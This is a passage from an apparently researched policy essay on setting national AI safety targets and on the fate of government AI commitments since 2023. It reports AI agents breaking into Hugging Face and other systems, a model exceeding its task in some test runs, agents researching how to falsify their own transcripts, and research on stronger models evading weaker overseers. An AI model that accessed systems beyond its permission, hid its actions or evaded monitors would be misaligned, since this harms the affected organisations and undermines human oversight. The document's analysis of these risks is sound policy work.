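Koessler and colleagues list further objections, including that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Events would rarely show that an estimate was too low. If a company puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 1 in 100, there is still a 90% chance that the next ten years pass without a catastrophe. Companies could also stay within a limit for each model while the total risk grows. A developer that accepts an extra 0.01% chance of disaster with every release, an illustrative figure from Koessler and colleagues,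 would reach 0.4% after 40 releases. A national ceiling would therefore have to cover all developers together, and somebody would have to divide it among them.

The case for a ceiling on risk is that companies accept some risk anyway, and a number forces them to decide in advance how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for companies to rationalize a release, and that a ceiling leaves them free to replace safeguards that stop working. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the number, since the public bears the risk.

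By 2025, companies had written far more about risk but still hadn't agreed on numerical limits. Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies failed to set quantitative risk tolerances. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve policies would have scored 52%. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), reviewed the wider field and found that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. They also found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

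Anthropic has explained its reasoning more fully than most developers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, on a chain of claims. Two of these are that unknown, pervasive and severe misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

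These phrases can be read very differently. One reader might take them to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves at most a 0.25% chance of catastrophe by this route. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves at most 4.5%, or 18 times as much. Under the 1% ceiling, the first reader would allow the models and the second would stop them, although both accept the whole argument.

METR's several reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 show how much an outsider can check. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk from models that automate AI research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were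 not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. The capability argument weakens with each new model, so it is an uncomfortable basis for a target meant to last decades.

METR's reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. For a probability ceiling, these doubts matter more than the verdict of "low". If neither the company nor its reviewer can tell 0.5% from 5%, an official ceiling of 1% would mostly produce paperwork. The reviewers' access was also limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

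A model can cross a capability threshold before anybody is sure that it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report. Updating a threshold may be sensible when the old wording fits badly, but a national target could not rest on thresholds that companies can change.

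*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Max Tegmark and colleagues, proposes that companies calculate the risk more directly by estimating the probability that a very powerful AI system escapes human control. The paper calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who accepted odds of slightly less than one in three million that the first nuclear test in 1945 would set off a runaway reaction.

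Their method treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI system that oversees and a stronger one that tries to evade oversight. They gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Then they estimated how often oversight would work if people supervised a slightly stronger system, which supervised a still stronger one, and so on up a chain. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final system, the best chains succeeded in 52% of debates but only about 10% of attempts to catch a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code.

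Anyone can rerun such games and check the results, which isn't possible with a phrase like "somewhat likely". But the games estimate only the chance that oversight fails when a system tries to evade it. Calculating a yearly probability of catastrophe also requires estimating how many attempts there would be and how many of them would end in catastrophe. Extrapolating from games between present models to far more capable systems is also a guess. For now, the method could show whether oversight is getting better or worse relative to the models, and a government might do better to publish that trend than to set a ceiling.

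### Independent tests for every model

A coverage target avoids most of these problems because a civil servant can check it against a list of released models. If developers release 20 advanced models in a year and an independent body has tested 15 of them, coverage is 75%.

A few numbers of this kind already exist. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. These are four of the best-known developers, but the pilot included no company from China, where developers make some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Casper expects a large AI-assisted attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded commercial one. A country could therefore meet a target of 90% coverage while the untested 10% posed most of the danger.

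A target that counted only models tested before release would have a second gap, because it would miss harm caused by unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test included one of OpenAI's unreleased internal models, so such a target would have recorded nothing wrong in July 2026.

Testing can cause harm. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access, as was then standard, and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. A government that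 requires more tests should also say where they take place, and the count should probably start when a company first uses a model internally.

A coverage target also needs to define "independent." Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that company policy determines what access METR gets. Anthropic has promised six METR staff something close to an employee's access, which is better than reading a report. But when four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI had roughly doubled the pace of the company's progress, Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. METR took no payment for its OpenAI investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Bank examiners have a legal right to access. A coverage target that allowed anything weaker would let each company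 choose how closely to be examined.

Companies could also game the target in easier ways. They could present a new model as an update of one that has already passed, or commission the quickest test that qualifies. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as warning that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that results can change with the order of the answer options. For example, if a test rewards refusals, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly while turning away people in crisis. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge the models it sells, but its warning applies to its own scores too.

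Even an honest measure of coverage counts only an output, like the number of smoke alarms handed out. WSP required a safety performance indicator to have a quantitative relationship to casualties, and nobody appears to have shown that independently tested models do less harm. For smoke alarms, there is at least evidence from house fires. Coverage is still useful before such evidence exists for AI, because without tests there would be no results to link to harm later.

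### What officials could count today

Governments could also set targets for precursors. In its June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. By then METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia this year.

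Counts like these depend heavily on how hard people look. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed, while preparing material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

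The company deserves some credit for the second search, but a rate can easily mislead. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million. A company with a target for incidents per transcript could appear about 2,500 times safer by including more harmless transcripts. An official count would need a fixed denominator, such as the number of cybersecurity tests in which the model could reach the internet.

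Standard tests solve the denominator problem, because every model faces the same tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers in the house-fire country run every advanced model through the same 25 scenarios and record how often it cheats. One developer's model cheats in 1% of runs, a second developer's in 5% and a third's in 60%.

A spread that wide would be useful, because nobody could call a rate of 60% unavoidable when another developer's model has a rate of 1%. The tests are also easy to repeat, unlike crashes. The British institute's result of nine in 43 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%, so another 43 runs would not be enough to judge whether a target to halve it had been met. With roughly 190 runs of each model, testers would have a good chance of detecting a halving, without waiting years for the data.

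Cheating rates can mislead, however. The model with the lowest rate could still join something like the Hugging Face attack, because the 25 scenarios might not include an impossible task or a way for agents to contact each other. A low rate can also mean a large number of cheats, since 1% of a million runs is 10,000. If developers halve the rate while customers triple their use, the total rises by half. A model that learns to cheat without leaving a trace would score zero, and this is a serious possibility because agents spent days in July researching how to falsify their own transcripts.

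If a government announced a ceiling of 5%, developers would have a strong reason to train models on the 25 scenarios. To prevent this, officials could keep the scenarios secret and replace them often, as examiners do. Anthropic's August report lists another limitation: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Models could still recognise secret scenarios that look artificial, so officials would also want figures from ordinary use, which only the companies have.

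Detection time might be harder to game than a cheating rate. More than two days passed between the first message on the agents' board and the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could have its own team plant harmless rogue activity at each developer, without warning, and record how long the company takes to notice. The company would not know which events were planted, so the easiest way to do well would be to watch its agents closely. A national target of, say, four hours by 2030 would be less ambitious than "no catastrophes", but inspectors could tell within a year whether developers were meeting it.

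## What has become of AI safety commitments when governments or priorities changed?

No government has yet dropped a safety target for advanced AI, because none appears to have set one. Among the closest candidates, the declaration on human control of AI that 22 countries made in September 2026 named no level of harm. *AI Safety Forum*, a mid-2026 speech by Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, lists three goals for Australia's AI Safety Institute, but all are tasks: testing models, supporting regulators and helping to shape international rules. Six American companies have agreed with President Trump on deadlines for hiring auditors and holding board meetings, but not for reducing harm.

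Since 2023, governments have made AI safety commitments that are weaker than targets, in the form of executive orders, testing institutes, laws and promises to legislate. Several of these have already been through a change of government or priorities, so we can compare what happened to their wording, ambition and institutions, but not their results, because none of them included a measure of harm.

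### The American order of 2023 and its partial return

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest AI models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to do so during his campaign, but the order was one of 78 presidential documents he revoked together in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in 2024 that would have made the companies' reports a regular duty, but it had not finalised the rule, so the reporting requirement ended with the order.

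AI safety returned to the federal agenda within 17 months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and on 2 June Trump signed an order of his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need attention. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section of the order that sets up this process cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

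Trump's new AI safety review resembles the Biden requirement he revoked only fairly loosely, although PPC Land, a trade news site, wrote in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) that the two are closely matched. Biden required companies to report on several dangers, including biological weapons, but the companies ran the tests themselves. Trump's review gives the government access to the model, but only if the company agrees, and it concentrates on cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists some similar tasks in both orders and describes a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against outside threats.

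### A shutdown by letter

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It argued that other models already on the market could do the same things.

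The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and let Fable 5 return on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the department did all this by letter and published nothing in the government's official journal. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to launch the model widely.

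The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but the order of events supports its claim, since OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor. Two cases in one month are still weak evidence of a system. Outsiders can't look for more, because the administration reportedly finished its review framework in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October. Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that no outsiders knew which models the framework covered.

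The government has therefore intervened more strongly under Trump than under Biden, but with fewer public rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes judging such a system by whether it is a governance process, with published thresholds and fixed timelines, or discretion, which depends on relationships. A government can publish its thresholds while keeping its tests secret. For decades, the United States published in its export rules the encryption key length that brought a product under control, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

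An earlier reversal had made a public process harder. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this left the department with no obvious category for Anthropic's models and forced it to rely on a strained reading of its rules.

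The Atlantic Council concludes that only an Act of Congress would bind the next administration. In one respect the June shutdown is even easier to undo than Biden's order, which Trump had to revoke in public. A successor who disliked the new practice could simply stop sending letters.

### The American testing institute

The Commerce Department had also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Trump's officials kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre would keep testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

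For about a year, the change seemed to narrow the institute's remit but leave most of its arrangements in place. The institute had signed agreements under Biden to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the Commerce Department still had a testing agreement with Anthropic when the department shut the company's models down. In July 2026 the centre judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was roughly level with an American one released about six months earlier.

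The US centre for AI safety then weakened under the same president. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been standing in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump has ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

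The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It may help the centre advise the president, but a body whose figures a future target might depend on should not be so close to the White House.

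### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes four measures that each company is to adopt:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use;
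- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord that top tech firms signed to "self-police" AI development "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Its signatories accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), some of the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to.

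Deadlines followed on 3 December. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A California law passed in October may fill part of the gap by creating a way to validate AI auditors.

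Even so, the deadlines are an improvement on most voluntary pledges, since anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. They measure outputs, like the smoke alarms handed out in the house-fire example. One of the controls comes closer to an outcome. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". The July break-in at Hugging Face was an event of this kind, and officials could count such events if the companies had to report them.

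The accord has not yet faced a change of president, but a similar set of promises has. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Biden secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. Trump never revoked them, because a president can't revoke a company's promise, but his White House stopped asking the companies about them. Five of the six companies in the new accord had also signed under Biden. Microsoft and Amazon signed then but have not joined the new accord, though Microsoft is developing advanced models of its own.

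### Institutes without laws

Britain's institute has done better than the American one. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour won the July 2024 election, kept the institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It now focuses more on crime and national security, as in the United States, but it still tests advanced models and publishes its findings. The autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

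Labour's other commitment has fared worse. In its 2024 manifesto, the party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later no bill had appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Labour had a large enough majority throughout to pass a bill.

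The government now puts international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers hope to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common standards. This makes some sense, because most advanced models come from abroad. But the G20 includes the United States, and on the day of the accord Trump said of working with China on AI, "Why would I want to do anything?" A law that depends on such an agreement could be delayed for a long time.

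Ministers seem to believe British law has some power over AI even without the binding rules in the manifesto. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause they proposed in October for a cybersecurity bill, still before parliament, that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. If the clause passes, the government could inspect companies, but it would still not have introduced those binding rules.

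Australia moved from planning compulsory AI rules to relying on existing laws under the same Labor government. In September 2024 ministers proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. Labor was re-elected in May 2025, and its national AI plan that December left the guardrails out. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, builds on established laws and adds an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise existing regulators. Ministers wrote that they would not hesitate to intervene if more regulation were needed.

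By mid-2026 the institute was testing models, and Charlton was warning about AI systems that cheat and deceive. He noted that aircraft need airworthiness certification before they can fly. The last of the ten abandoned guardrails would have required something similar, an assessment certifying that a developer complied with the other nine. The institute can test a model, but Charlton stressed that it is not a regulator, so it can't keep a model out of the country.

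Canada's AI bill lapsed in 2025, and the government did not bring it back even though the same party stayed in power. The AI and Data Act, part of a larger bill that the Liberal government had introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and ministers had proposed amendments to cover general-purpose ones. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every bill that had not passed. The Liberals won the election that April under Mark Carney, but the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would not bring the act back as it was and would put more weight on economic benefits. Canada's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, outlasted the bill, and Australia signed a cooperation agreement with it in May 2026.

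All three countries kept or created a testing institute while giving up or postponing binding rules. A likely reason is that an institute without powers places few demands on companies. It can even help them. The technology trade group techUK had asked for the extra money for the British institute, and OpenAI has lobbied for more funding for the American one. The nuclear safety goals of 1986 lasted partly because they required little of plant owners, and the institutes may have survived for the same reason.

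Government institutes that test AI models depend on the goodwill of the companies that make them. ITPro reports that Britain's institute recently regained access to major American models before their release, which means it had been without that access for a time. Conner's open questions about the secret American framework include whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

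### The two laws that passed

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 after the European Parliament voted for it by 523 to 46. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment came into force that moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed the change, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

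The delay to parts of the EU AI Act rewarded those who had waited to comply. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when the Act passed and when the Commission proposed the delay, but a more right-wing parliament, elected in June 2024, probably made the delay easier to pass. The damage to the Act's rules on advanced AI is limited, because developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that began in August 2025.

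South Korea's AI Basic Act is the clearest case of a law that outlasted a change of power. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025, and the law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

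This is a mild test, though. Lee's party held most Assembly seats when the law passed, and its members voted for it, so no opponent of the law ever took power. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would impose none for at least the first year. New Zealand's climate law showed that a nearly unanimous vote may not protect a measure once people begin to feel its costs.

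### What survived

The United States is the only country where a new governing party revoked its predecessor's commitment. Elsewhere, governments postponed or abandoned plans that they or their own party had made, which is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Elections damaged the testing institutes less than expected, and all of them still exist.

| Commitment | Wording | Ambition | Machinery | Cause of the change |
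| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Fell, then rose in 2026 for cyber risks, without published rules | Compulsory reporting ended; a voluntary review began in 2026 | Election, then alarm about a new model |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed twice | Narrowed to security | Still exists, with no permanent head and no recent public reports | Election, then decisions by the same president |
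| White House accord, 2026 | In place | Voluntary, with no penalties | Teams and auditors due by 31 December | No change of president yet |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed once | Narrowed to security | Kept, with more money | Survived an election |
| UK bill on the most powerful models | Replaced by a wish for international agreement first | Postponed without a date | Never created | Change of priorities within one party |
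| Canada's AI and Data Act | Lapsed before it passed | Binding rules abandoned | Never created, though a separate institute survives | Prorogation, then a change of priorities within one party |
| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Dropped in December 2025 | Existing laws instead of new ones | A testing institute without regulatory powers | Change of priorities within one party |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Kept | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Kept | Change of priorities under the same Commission president |
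| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Kept | Kept, but without fines for at least a year | In force since January 2026 | Survived an election |

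## How far do political parties agree on AI safety?

Republican and Democratic voters in the United States are almost equally worried about AI, but they differ on how much the government should do about it, and politicians within each party disagree too. In Britain, politicians from several parties have signed a statement in favour of binding rules, but the government has not introduced a bill. A lasting target needs agreement on action as well as on the danger. Even then, a later government can weaken it, as happened to New Zealand's methane target after a near-unanimous climate vote.

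### What American voters think

In November 2025 the Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). They differ more on regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican majority is small enough that a different question wording might reverse it.

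Few of these questions include a trade-off. Gallup came closest in September 2025, when 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development. Some of them may have been thinking mainly about their personal data, and slower development is easy to accept for people who don't expect to lose out from it.

AI was prominent in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, so someone worried that a local data centre would raise their electricity bills would give the same answer as someone worried about rogue AI agents. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports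 that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### Four proposals in Congress

Four proposals cover most of the range of opinion in Congress.

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
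| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the homeland security secretary order them to | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senate talks | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) | Give developers a legal duty to take care to prevent catastrophes | Stalled in September 2026 |
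| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent, allied with the Democrats), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence for good, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act covers anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places more duties on larger developers. Under the June draft, companies with over $500 million in annual revenue would have faced an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft defined catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law.

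Lieu and Moran's bill is narrower. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu has argued that the government needs options between doing nothing and a shutdown that affects the whole world, which is a fair criticism of the letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June.

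Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models and letting companies challenge that decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The proposal might also have let the commerce secretary send auditors to test the companies' products.

The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence by a list of abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would already qualify, and the ban would be far more restrictive than its name suggests.

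None of the four bills, as their sponsors describe them, sets a level of harm or risk for the country to reach by a certain date. They would create measures such as audits and emergency powers, so Congress could pass any of them and the country would still have no safety target.

### Where the parties split

The longest-running dispute is over whether a federal law should override state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to override state laws, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Obernolte and Trahan draft as the third attempt. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use them. Two technology industry groups supported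 it, while the main union federation and several consumer groups objected. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Seven weeks later, Lieu introduced his own bill with a Republican.

The practical question is whether federal rules should be a minimum or a maximum. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. New York could keep its shorter deadline under a federal minimum. A federal maximum would override that deadline and let companies follow one rule everywhere, which is much of what they hope to gain from a federal law.

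The election made this compromise harder. Politico reported in November that Trahan was changing the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would also require audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have a House majority from January, so they need his support there less, but the next Republican majority could more easily treat a bill without him as Democratic policy.

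Politicians divide less predictably over liability and licensing. Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue a developer when its AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. Another Hawley bill, also co-sponsored by Democrats, would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* says the department could nationalise the models. Democrats disagree about licences. The National Law Review reports that their proposals range from standards written by a government institute to federal charters like those that banks need.

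Republicans are also divided. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes a conflict between President Trump's allies in the technology industry and conservatives who worry about families, religion and jobs. Few Republicans have gone as far as Sanders, but AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that some have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down.

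Parties can agree on a problem and still fail to pass a law. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to stop data centres from raising household energy costs. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that the bill failed in the Senate, although 57 of the 100 senators voted to take it up. The bill only required state regulators to consider making companies pay, and most Democratic senators wanted to make payment compulsory. The election was weeks away, so both parties also had reasons to prefer campaigning on the issue to passing a law.

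### What 60 votes and a veto mean

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Democrats will have 56 senators from January 2027, so they will need at least four Republican votes. In the House they have at least 259 of the 435 seats, more than enough to pass a bill.

Trump can also veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill the president wants, such as the defence budget. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But his talks with Klobuchar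 had stopped two months earlier, and Everett and Gold (2026) quote him as "frustrated" that they had no agreement in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The 60-vote rule would help an AI law last, since a later majority would normally need 60 votes to repeal it. The June draft would have lost much of this protection because its audit and transparency duties expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Just 41 senators could block the renewal of a law like that. If it passed in 2027, it could lapse in 2030 without a repeal vote, much as Britain's road casualty targets did.

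### The case against new rules

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and the leaders of several competitors agreed. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a post in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His suspicion of their motives has some basis, because large companies can gain from rules that burden smaller competitors more. But those motives are little evidence about whether the danger is real, and researchers who have resigned over it have no such advantage to protect.

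Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports a more practical objection from Trump, that existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The claim has some support, since his administration used one of those powers to shut down two Anthropic models, but the powers didn't give anyone a published standard to meet.

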